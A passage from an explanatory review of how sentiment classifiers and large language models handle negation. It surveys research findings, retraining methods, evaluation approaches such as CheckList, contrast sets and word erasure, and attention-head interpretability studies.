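Aithal and Tan also trained BERT on whole reviews and applied it to single sentences. In negative reviews, it labelled 88.6% of the sentences with a negation as negative, compared with 73.1% of all sentences. In positive reviews, it labelled 44.7% of the sentences with a negation as negative. Nobody checked these labels by hand, so it's unclear which sentences were true complaints and which BERT marked down because of a "not". But BERT wasn't relying on negation alone, since it labelled more than half of the negated sentences in positive reviews as positive.

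The same shortcut is much cruder in some chatbots. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 simple statements from a dictionary database and asked language models whether each was true or false. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot model, called almost any statement with a negation false. It was right on 85.1% of the negated statements in a group where most were false, such as "Bills are never part of birds", but on only 2.6% in a group where most were true, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies".

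### "Unhelpful" and "not helpful"

Training gives a classifier even less reason to use the cue when the negation is an affix such as "un-". In SST-2, 28% of the negations are affixal, and only 23% of those are important, compared with 42% of negations that are separate words, such as "not" or "never". But a model doesn't need to work out the effect of "un-" if it has learned "unpleasant" as a whole word.

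It isn't obvious that models can recognize negative prefixes and suffixes, because they don't see whole words. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, choosing them by how often they occur rather than by what they mean, so "illogical" may begin with the piece "ill". *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) tested the tokenizers of several models on 2,089 words negated by a prefix or suffix. The best one kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate piece about 75% of the time, and BERT's did so about half the time.

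Given a short explanation and two examples, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the negated words as negated and 99.7% of the others as not negated. Its accuracy had no significant correlation with whether the tokenizer had split the word in the right place. It was right only 43% of the time on made-up negations like "dis-roagly", which suggests that it mostly learned real negated words individually. But that test is a little unfair, because many of the errors involved affixes like "a-" and "re-", which only sometimes negate.

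Knowing a negated word as a unit also affects how models handle sentiment. GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise a word such as "fearless" as negated because it is a compliment. When Truong's group asked for the sentiment of single words, GPT-4 and two smaller models were nearly perfect on the negative ones, but the smaller models also called many neutral words negative. On film-review sentences with affixal negation, the three models did about as well as on other sentences, or better. Accuracy fell slightly when the group rewrote "uninteresting" as "not interesting". Truong and colleagues concluded that an affix is a stronger sign of sentiment than "not". Accuracy may also have fallen because "not interesting" is milder than "uninteresting".

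A much larger difference between the two forms appeared on a task unrelated to sentiment. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements like "Savir is probably going to be at the party". Some questions began "Is it incorrect that…?" and others, otherwise identical, began "Is it not correct that…?". The models were right 52.3% of the time with "incorrect" and 33.6% with "not correct". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 78.5% to 17.5%.

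This result shows that models handle "not" and prefixed negation differently, but it is weak evidence that they misread a plain statement like "The staff was not helpful". "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" is a normal way to ask someone to agree, and a person who thinks he will be there answers yes. Sonnet answered yes to 84.5% of the "not" questions and to 23.5% of the prefixed ones, so it may have read the "not" questions that way. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could.

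### Retraining as a test

If skewed examples cause these errors, training in which negation matters should reduce them, and the improvement should extend to negation cues and sentence forms that the new training left out. A model that only learns new surface patterns will improve only on those patterns. Developers can add reviews that people have edited to reverse the sentiment, or adjust only the internal components that process "not". The methods below instead label parts of sentences, teach the scope of negation alongside sentiment, or add a task that requires reading the cue.

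Barnes and colleagues trained BERT on the treebank's 155,019 rated phrases instead of 8,544 whole sentences, so that it saw separate ratings for a phrase with and without its "not". On their collection of hard sentences, accuracy on those with negation rose from 23.9% to 38.6%, while overall accuracy rose from 23.0% to 31.1%. The negation figures match 21 and 34 correct out of 88 sentences, a gain of 13 sentences. Part of this gain is an artefact, because the collection consists of sentences that an earlier BERT got wrong. The sentence-trained model therefore scores zero on everything taken from the treebank, and almost any other model would look better. The more meaningful result is that accuracy rose more on negation than overall.

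The same group then taught scope directly. In *Improving sentiment analysis with multi-task learning of negation*, Barnes, Velldal and Øvrelid (2020) trained one LSTM network to classify sentiment as its main task and find negations in text as an auxiliary task, with some layers serving both. It did better on several standard English sentiment datasets than a network trained on sentiment labels alone. *Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification* reports a similar benefit for classifiers that judge the opinion about one particular thing in a sentence, which were not robust to negation before. Both results support the idea that sentiment labels by themselves teach too little about scope.

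Grammar may help in the same way. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, trained a transformer on both sentiment and the grammatical relations between words, using a parser only during training. Their best version beat one trained without grammar on 10 of 11 datasets in seven languages. They give negation as a reason for using grammar, but the overall gain could come from other ways that grammar helps.

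#### A reason for doubt

*This is not a Dataset* allows a cleaner experiment because García-Ferrero and colleagues could control exactly which negations a model saw. They first trained Vicuna on affirmative statements only. It then got 95.7% of new affirmative statements right but only about 6% of negated ones, so it was answering as if the negation weren't there. Trained only on negated statements, it got 4.5% of the affirmative ones right. Trained on both, it reached 95.7% overall, up from 57.8%. This is good evidence that a model's treatment of negation depends on what its training examples reward.

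Whether the training carried over depended on the type of negation. The group separated negations of a whole clause ("Kissing is not commonly done by engineers") from negations of part of one ("Bricks are made of clay in no context"). For each row below, the group added one type to the affirmative statements in training.

| Negation in training | Accuracy on whole-clause negation | Accuracy on part-clause negation |
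|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Whole-clause | 96.1% | 34.6% |
| Part-clause | 95.1% | 95.7% |

Training Vicuna on "in no context" prepared it for "not", but training it on "not" didn't prepare it for "in no context". Training on one kind of statement, such as those about synonyms, also didn't carry over to all the others. The group concluded that the model had learned repeated patterns rather than negation itself. The statements come from templates and many are odd (one native speaker found 20% of a sample plausible, another 46%), which makes patterns easier to pick up than in real reviews.

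#### Training on reversed sentences

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used ordinary text and changed the task so that ignoring negation no longer pays. The method works as follows:

1. Take two consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images".
2. Reverse the second by adding or removing a cue, which gives "It displayed some images".
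3. Train BERT or RoBERTa to tell the real continuation from the reversed one.

In BERT's original training, the false continuation was a random sentence from the training texts, and a model can often reject such a sentence from its content. In the retraining, the true and false continuations differ in little except the negation. In a second task, the model sees only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation.

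Rezaei and Blanco did the reversing with simple rules that cover only "not", "n't" and "never", and 96 of the 100 samples they checked were correct. They had also tried GPT-4 and Llama-2, but these models kept changing other words too, which left the meaning the same.

The main test was CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages and edited versions of them, with more than 200 negation cues across the set. After the reversal training, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.0%, and BERT-large's from 48.5% to 51.9%. Training on three cues therefore helped on a test with over 200, although these overall figures don't separate questions about those three from the rest. Part of the gain is unrelated to negation, since RoBERTa-large improved by 1.5 points on passages that people had edited to remove it. On inference problems with added negations, the same model gained half a point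 on one dataset and nothing on another.

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* tested which cues are worth training on. It trained models to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation, with separate training sets for affixal cues, other single words, and phrases like "no longer". The table gives accuracy on CondaQA. The models in the second row had the same amount of extra training on affirmative text, with random sentences as the false continuations.

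| Extra training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 54.1% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Affirmative text only | 46.0% | 63.9% | 32.3% | 51.8% |
| Single-word cues | 48.3% | 65.2% | 48.8% | 59.1% |
| Multi-word cues | 48.9% | 65.4% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Affixal cues | 50.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% | 59.6% |

Retraining on affixal cues gave the largest gain for all four models, but most of RoBERTa's apparent 14-point gain was unrelated to negation. Retraining on affirmative text alone raised its score by almost 10 points, and the same model without retraining had scored 64.9% in the 2025 study. That leaves about four points for affixal cues and one for single-word cues. The larger Llama model's gain of 0.7 points was not statistically significant.

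The affixal training carried over to other kinds of negation. RoBERTa-large reached 70.7% on questions about single-word cues after affixal training, compared with 67.5% after training on single-word cues themselves. This is likely because the affixal set was more varied, with 167 different cues, whereas "not" alone made up 42% of the single-word set. When the study gave each type six cues and equal numbers of examples, affixal training still gave the best results, but its lead for RoBERTa-large shrank to 0.3 points.

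Neither of these studies tested sentiment, so their gains may not transfer to reviews. The final round of training also had a large effect in the 2026 study. On NMoNLI, a test of inference with negation, RoBERTa-large scored 6.0% after training on ordinary inference examples, and the best of the new pre-training sets raised that only to 21.5%. Models trained on NMoNLI's own examples, where the negation matters, scored over 99%.

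## How tests show whether a classifier reads a negation

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a held-out test set, which contains labelled texts from the same source as the training examples. If negation rarely decides the label in the training texts, it rarely does in the test texts either. This is why ignoring every negation cue in SST-2 would lower a classifier's accuracy by only about six points.

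A classifier can misread negations and still score well on sentences that contain them, because most negations leave the sentiment unchanged. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and measured accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. On the 18% of sentences that contain a negation, the accuracies were 91.5% and 93.9%. But on sentences the group wrote to test negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT mislabeled 84.8% and RoBERTa 7.2%.

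The high and low scores are compatible. Only 157 of the 872 sentences in SST-2's validation set are negated, so 91.5% accuracy on them means about 13 mistakes. A set this small may contain no sentence that ends in "but it wasn't", and a classifier could then fail on that construction every time without lowering its score.

### Telling three faults apart

A useful test also shows what kind of mistake a classifier makes. Suppose three classifiers correctly label "good" as praise and "bad" as criticism but mishandle "not". The first ignores negation, and the second treats any negation as a sign of a complaint. The third reverses every sentiment word in a sentence that contains a negation cue, even words outside the cue's scope. The table shows how each would label four invented sentences. In the last two, the negation is irrelevant to the correct label.

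| Sentence | Correct label | Ignores negation | Treats any negation as negative | Reverses the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was not good | Negative | Positive (wrong) | Negative | Negative |
| The food was not bad | Positive or neutral | Negative (wrong) | Negative (wrong) | Positive |
| We did not book, and the food was good | Positive | Positive | Negative (wrong) | Negative (wrong) |
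| We did not book, and the food was bad | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive (wrong) |

All three classifiers score 50%, but each has a different pattern of errors. A tester who tries only "not good" will catch only the classifier that ignores negation. Adding "not bad" also catches the one that treats any negation as negative. The classifier that reverses the whole sentence passes both tests and fails only on the irrelevant negations.

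A scope can also be too narrow. A classifier that applies "not" only to the next word or two would get all four sentences right and still label "I don't think the food was good" positive. To find this fault, a tester moves the cue further from the word it negates and changes as little else as possible.

The tester should also run the plain versions, "The food was good" and "The food was bad". If the classifier gets those wrong, the problem is in its vocabulary. Real classifiers are rarely as consistent as these three, so a tester needs many sentences of each type.

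### CheckList

CheckList, the method that Ribeiro's group introduced, generates such sentences in bulk. It borrows from software engineering the idea of judging a program only by its outputs for chosen inputs, so it also works on a paid service whose internals are secret. The tester draws up a table with one row for each ability, such as vocabulary or negation, and one column for each of three types of test:

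- **Minimum functionality tests** are short sentences with a known label, such as "The food is not poor".
- **Invariance tests** change something that should not matter, such as the name of a city in a tweet to an airline. The classifier fails if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.
- **Directional expectation tests** make a change whose effect is known. After the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, the sentiment score should not rise by more than 0.1.

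Only the minimum functionality tests need labelled sentences. To write them quickly, the tester makes a template with slots, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". With "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first slot, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third, the software produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. A language model can suggest more words for a slot, and the tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral. The failure rate is the share of sentences to which the classifier gives a label that the test rules out. Google's sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

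The group tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. It also tested BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Example | Allowed label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is Australian | Neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| This aircraft is not private | Neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
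| The food is not poor | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | Negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty | Negative | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

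Microsoft's service classified "not poor" as positive or neutral about four times in five, so it neither ignored negation nor treated every "not" as negative. But it failed almost every time neutral words separated the negation word from "great", which is consistent with a negation scope that is too narrow. Amazon's results show the same pattern. Google's service failed on over half of the negated negative sentences and three quarters of the negated positive ones, which looks more like ignoring negation.

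The three services labelled nearly all of the plain neutral sentences correctly, but they mislabelled 40% to 74% of the negated ones. "Not" therefore seems to have carried some sentiment of its own, most likely negative, though Ribeiro and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the services gave.

BERT and RoBERTa learned sentiment from the same labelled film reviews, so the gap between their failure rates, 84.8% and 7.2%, must come mainly from their earlier training on ordinary text. RoBERTa's low rate would mean little by itself, since a classifier that called everything positive would also pass that test. CheckList therefore also tests the opposite case, "I thought the aircraft would be beautiful, but it wasn't", which the classifier must label negative.

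The group published the tests with high failure rates, so the table shows where the systems failed, not how often a customer would notice. The sentences in each row of the table also come from one or two templates. A classifier that misreads one sentence will probably misread others from the same template, so hundreds of failures may reflect a single weakness.

### Sentences with "never" and "anything"

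"Any", "anything" and "ever" are negative polarity items, words that appear only in certain contexts, chiefly under a negation. English speakers say "John didn't eat any of it" but not "John ate any of it". Such a word signals a negation to a reader, and a classifier could use it the same way.

Verma, Kim and Walter (2018), in *Syntactical Analysis of the Weaknesses of Sentiment Analyzers*, wrote 150 sentences to test whether Google's service and Stanford CoreNLP could read a negation. CoreNLP's sentiment model is the tensor network from Socher's group. Ninety sentences resembled "Bill has never done anything terrible", and both systems got all 90 wrong. The other 60 resembled "Bill has done something terrible". Google's service labelled 51 of those correctly and CoreNLP labelled 28.

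The 0% scores are less serious than they look because Verma's group accepted only the label "positive" and counted "neutral" as an error. CheckList accepts either label for a negated criticism. Saying that someone has never done anything terrible is only faint praise, so "neutral" is a reasonable label. The stricter requirement also explains how the tensor network could score 0% here after doing well in its developers' test, which required only that negation make the output less negative.

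The experiment also can't show that "anything" caused the errors, because every negated sentence contained "anything" and every affirmative one contained "something". A negated sentence without "anything", such as "Bill has never been terrible", would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of negation. Verma's group concluded that this class of model can't learn how a negation cue affects words later in the sentence. They pointed out that CoreNLP's training data contained phrases with "has never", so the model had seen the pattern. But a few examples may not be enough when most negations in that data make no difference to the label.

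### Editing real reviews

Template sentences are simple and artificial, so another approach is to change a real review just enough to reverse its sentiment. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers $0.65 a review to do this for 2,440 film reviews. The edited review had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and the group kept one version at random. The two workers' edits overlapped by only about a quarter, so there are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment.

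The group then trained several classifiers on different mixtures of original and edited reviews. Each cell below gives accuracy on original test reviews, then on edited ones.

| Training reviews | Word-weight model | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
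| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

When trained only on original reviews, the word-weight model does no better than guessing on the edited ones. It associates "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones, and the editors had no reason to change those words. When the training set contains both versions of a review, "horror" appears once with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label. The last row shows that the improvement comes not just from having more reviews. Training on both versions also helped BERT on other kinds of text. It scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% on tweets, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% after training on the same number of original reviews.

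These results are weak evidence about how a classifier handles negation. A model that adds up word weights cannot make "not" act on "good", yet after training on edited reviews it labelled 91.2% of the edited test reviews correctly. Most edits must therefore have replaced sentiment words. The group sorted the common edits into eight kinds, such as replacing an adjective, hinting at sarcasm or changing the star rating, none of which is specifically negation. However, editors often deleted "nothing" and "never" when turning a bad review into a good one.

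BERT could also tell an edited review from an original one 77.3% of the time, so classifiers' gains on edited reviews may come partly from learning the editors' habits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticize small edits as simplistic. They had a language model write looser versions with the opposite sentiment, and in some settings classifiers trained on these did better than those trained on the hand-edited reviews.

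#### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts do the editing. They recommend that a dataset's builders take examples from its test set, alter each one slightly so that the correct label usually changes, and group the original with its altered versions. The editors shouldn't consult a model while they work, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses. For sentiment, three researchers spent about 70 hours editing reviews that Kaushik's group had used. In one review, they changed a viewer's "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy".

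The group scores a model by its consistency, which is the share of sets in which it labels every version correctly:

*consistency* = (sets with no errors) / (all sets)

BERT correctly labeled 93.8% of the 488 original test reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones. It labeled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs (the consistency score), so 22.2% of pairs had at least one error. The error rates on the original and edited reviews, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22%, almost the same figure, so BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, getting only one wrong means giving both the same label. In more than a fifth of the pairs, BERT kept the same label even though the edit reversed the sentiment.

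Members of the group who hadn't written the edits did about as well on the edited reviews (93.9%) as on a sample of the originals (94.3%). A BERT model from Kaushik's group with nearly the same accuracy on original reviews (93.2%) scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits, so the experts' edits were somewhat harder for BERT.

Some of the experts' edits involve negation, such as changing "It is really the weakest part of the movie" to "It is not the weakest part". Gardner and colleagues recommend recording which ability each edit tests, and they report separate scores for each ability on two other tasks, but not on film reviews. Their results therefore don't show how much of BERT's 9.6-point drop comes from negation.

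### Tracing a wrong label to words

Failure rates show that a classifier makes a mistake, but they identify its cause only indirectly. Researchers can also take one wrong label and ask which words produced it. The most direct way is to delete a word and see what happens. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, start from

*S* = −log *P*(correct label),

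where *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. *S* is 0 when the classifier is certain of the right answer and grows as it becomes less sure. The importance of a word is the relative change in *S* when the word disappears:

*importance* = (*S* without the word − *S*) / *S*

The group averages this over the test texts that contain the word. The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the group's scores, which range from about −0.9 to 104, are possible only with the order given here. The score is positive if the word helped the classifier and negative if the classifier did better without it.

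Suppose a classifier gives "The food was not good" only a 20% chance of being negative, so that *S* is 1.61.

1. Without "not", the chance falls to 5% and *S* rises to 3.00. The importance of "not" is (3.00 − 1.61) / 1.61 = +0.86.
2. Without "good", the chance rises to 70% and *S* falls to 0.36. The importance of "good" is (0.36 − 1.61) / 1.61 = −0.78.

"Not" moved the prediction towards the correct label, but too weakly to outweigh "good". If deleting "not" had left the classifier's output unchanged, the word's importance would be 0 and the classifier would be ignoring the negation.

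Erasure can also separate the other two faults. In "We did not book, and the food was good", deleting "not" raises the positive score of both the classifier that treats any negation as negative and the one that reverses the whole sentence. Deleting "good" lowers the first classifier's positive score, because "good" was its only evidence of praise, but raises the second's, because it had counted "good" as criticism.

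Li's group applied the method to three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and listed the words that misled them most. For an LSTM, the worst was "revelatory" (−0.90) in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which the treebank labels negative. Next was "lacks" (−0.88), in a review praising a film that makes up for what it lacks. "Skip" also misled the network in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The group found four common patterns in these errors: words that describe the story rather than its quality, contexts that reverse a word's usual sentiment, hypothetical or ironic remarks such as "i should be enjoying this", and contrast.

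They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination takes too long, so they trained a second model to choose the words, rewarding it more when it changed the label with fewer deletions. If removing "not" alone changes a "negative" label on "The food was not good", the label depends on the negation. That doesn't prove the classifier handles negation properly, since a classifier that treats any negation as negative would behave the same way.

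Erasure needs only the classifier's probabilities, so it works on any type of model. But deleting "not" creates a sentence with a different correct label, and deleting "good" leaves an unnatural fragment. The classifier's response to that fragment may not show how it treated the complete sentence. Scores for single words also can't show how two words affect each other.

#### Splitting the network's state

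*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) tests the phrase "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is strong praise. Erasure and three other methods missed the praise, giving "favorite" a neutral or negative score, because they measured the word's effect inside the phrase. The paper's own method, contextual decomposition, scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

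Contextual decomposition works on an LSTM's hidden state, *h*. It has four steps:

1. The researcher chooses a phrase, such as "good" or "not good".
2. After each word, the method splits the state into two parts, *h* = β + γ. The part β comes from the phrase alone, and γ contains everything that involves other words.
3. When the LSTM multiplies two sums together, the method multiplies them out term by term. Products that involve only the phrase go into β, and mixed products go into γ.
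4. At the end of the text, the classifier's final weights turn β into a score for the phrase.

The difficulty is that an LSTM also squashes its sums into a fixed range, and a squashed sum doesn't divide neatly. For two inputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, the method averages what *y*₁ adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

*L*(*y*₁) = ½ [tanh(*y*₁) + tanh(*y*₁ + *y*₂) − tanh(*y*₂)]

With *y*₁ = 2 and *y*₂ = −1, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to 0.76, the value of tanh(1) that the network computes.

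The researcher can then measure what "not" does to "good", beyond what each word contributes separately:

*interaction* = *score*("not good") − *score*("not") − *score*("good")

If "good" scores +2, "not" −0.5 and "not good" −1, the interaction is −1 − (2 − 0.5) = −2.5. If "bad" scores −2 and "not bad" +0.5, the interaction is 0.5 − (−2 − 0.5) = +3. Both interactions are zero for a classifier that ignores negation, and for one that adds a fixed penalty for every "not". Interactions of opposite sign for "good" and "bad" are therefore evidence that the network reverses or shifts the sentiment of the negated word.

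Murdoch's group used contextual decomposition to find such interactions in an LSTM that scored 87.2% on the treebank. Phrases such as "isn't a bad film" had clearly different interaction scores from phrases such as "isn't very interesting", and both groups lay at the outer edges of the range for all short phrases. With erasure, the two groups overlapped around zero. Contextual decomposition also handled contrast better. In a review that calls an actress easy to love "but" finds her choices hard to understand, it was the only method that gave the opening clause a positive score.

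The group judged the method largely by whether its scores agreed with people's ratings of the same phrases, but scores that look sensible don't always reflect what a network does. The 2020 paper *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* describes the decomposition as an approximation that cannot give a word's exact effect on the label. The formulas also follow the internal design of an LSTM, so they don't carry over to a transformer without new derivations.

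### Objections to the tests

The most common complaint about template tests is that nobody writes sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Ribeiro and colleagues reply that minimum functionality tests are meant to be easy, and that a system with the ability being tested should pass them. They also tried the method with the team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own negation benchmark. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many errors it hadn't known about.

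Templates find real errors, but they don't show how often those errors occur in real reviews. CheckList's other two types of test can use real tweets, but its worked example for Google's service tests negation only with template sentences. Contrast sets use real reviews but seldom isolate negation. The SST-2 sentences in which Hossain's group judged the negation important come closest to doing both, since the collection that Barnes's group made contains only known failures. RoBERTa did worse on the important negations than on the others, but the drop was much smaller than the templates suggest.

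Templates can also produce ungrammatical sentences, and a model may fail a test for that reason alone, as K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) noted in *Multilingual CheckList*. They generated tests in Hindi and nine other languages with the help of machine translation, and compared failure rates before and after people corrected the templates. They also measured how similar the sentences from different templates were, since a long list of near-copies tests very little.

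Some of the labels are open to dispute. CheckList requires "neutral" for "This aircraft is not private", but a passenger who writes that might be disappointed. The row is also not evidence about how BERT and RoBERTa handle negation, because they learned only the labels "positive" and "negative". Ribeiro's group counted their predictions as neutral when the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds, and both models failed almost as often on neutral sentences without "not". The dispute over labels doesn't affect the results for "but it wasn't", because that test accepts both "positive" and "neutral".

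Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a model's errors but can't confirm that it handles every similar input correctly, because no one can write every variation. CheckList has the same limitation.

### Results for large language models

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 report how well large language models do on sentiment tests with negation. CheckList's published failure rates are for systems from 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how current models perform.

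The closest evidence is older. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) ran CheckList's sentiment tests on seven models, including a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on SST-2 and its average pass rate over all the tests. This mean is low if either figure is low. ChatGPT scored 93.07 when simply asked to label the sentiment. Its average pass rate must therefore have been at least 87%, the rate that would give this score with perfect accuracy on SST-2. But the average covers every ability in the suite, from typing errors to place names, so it could hide a poor result on negation.

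Luz de Araujo and Roth also added written rules to the request, one for each ability the tests cover, and ChatGPT's score fell to 89.40. Across all models and four tasks, negation was among the abilities the rules harmed most. Judgements about neutral sentiment, which a rule could define, were among those that improved.

Broader comparisons give only a general picture. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 26 datasets and reports that large models do well on simple sentiment tasks but worse than smaller, specially trained models on tasks that require a deeper understanding of particular sentiment phenomena. Messerschmidt et al. (2026) object that most such studies compare models with earlier methods and rarely with human judgements.

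Newer tests that single out negation do not measure how well current models classify the sentiment of negated sentences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) includes "The movie was not good" and "I don't think it's not good" among 1,000 sentiment cases of six kinds, but GPT-2 dates from 2019. *Thunder-NUBench*, by Lee and colleagues, tests whether current models understand the meaning of a negated sentence, not its sentiment. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) and *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) use pairs of factual prompts, one with a negation and one without, that express no sentiment.

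## How large language models process the word "not"

Developers now often use large language models to label sentiment and edit text. Three studies from 2026 examined how such models process "not" by changing values inside them. None of the studies measured sentiment or tested the newest flagship models, and their results seem to conflict. In two of them, models mishandled roughly half of the negated prompts. In the third, models kept the negation in at least 93% of the sentences they translated, although four of those models were also tested in one of the other two studies.

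Hasan and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation, from 2023, of GPT-3 and related models. Larger models were no better at detecting negation than smaller ones, and were sometimes worse. Only training the models to follow instructions reduced the problem.

### Looking inside a model

Large language models are transformers, like BERT, but they write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and their attention draws only on earlier tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each layer runs many copies of attention in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned weights. After the last layer, the model turns the vector for the prompt's last token into a score for every token it could write next, with higher scores for likelier tokens.

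An attention head that gives a lot of weight to "not" may still have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing a value inside the model and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, one with "not" and one without, and copy a head's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes, that head's output affects it. Researchers can also switch heads off or add a vector of their own choosing to the model's activations.

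*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) applied this approach to the smallest GPT-2 and traced the model's response to negation to a small set of attention heads. Switching off these heads made the model much less sensitive to negation on the main prompts but more sensitive on a second set, so a head's role in one kind of text may not carry over to another.

### A shortcut that drowns out "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhejian Zhou and colleagues tested six base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Anyone can download these models' parameters. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and chose one correct answer for each prompt, here "frog" and "dog". A model passes the plain prompt if "frog" scores higher than "dog", and the negated prompt if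 "dog" scores higher. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Plain prompts right | Negated prompts right | Scores moved the right way | Negated prompts right, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
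| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models performed at about chance level on the negated prompts, but for every model, "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs. The shift was often too small to change the answer. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 4 points after the plain prompt and by only 1 point after the negated one, the model still answers "frog" and fails.

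This sensitivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that makes a model less sure of "frog" narrows the lead, and an unexpected word might do that as much as "not" does. The group ruled out chance by repeating the calculation with randomly chosen answer words, but that check doesn't rule out this explanation. The experiments on the models' internal parts are more convincing.

The group attributes the wrong answers to attention heads in the later layers. Because "amphibian" and "frog" often occur together, these shortcut heads raise the score of "frog" even when "not" comes before "amphibian". Such shortcuts produce completions like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

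To switch attention off, the group allowed a token to draw only on itself and on the first token, a start marker with no content. The change is fairly mild, because the last token of a prompt already gives those two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention. The group did this in every layer from a starting layer to the top, and tried different starting layers. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. The best starting layer was always in the upper half of the stack, where accuracy on plain prompts had already nearly reached its normal level.

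The last column of the table reports the best starting point for each model. The group picked these starting points on the same prompts, so the gains are somewhat overstated. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut heads are only part of the explanation.

The bias appears early in training. Zhou's group tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages and found that accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. We would expect this pattern if the model learns which words go together before it learns how "not" changes their meaning.

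#### Building "not Y" and suppressing Y

A model could reach "dog" in two ways. It could raise the scores of animals in general and lower those of amphibians, which the group calls suppression. Or it could build a vector for "not an amphibian" as a unit, which then raises the scores of other animals. The group calls this construction, and found both at work in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

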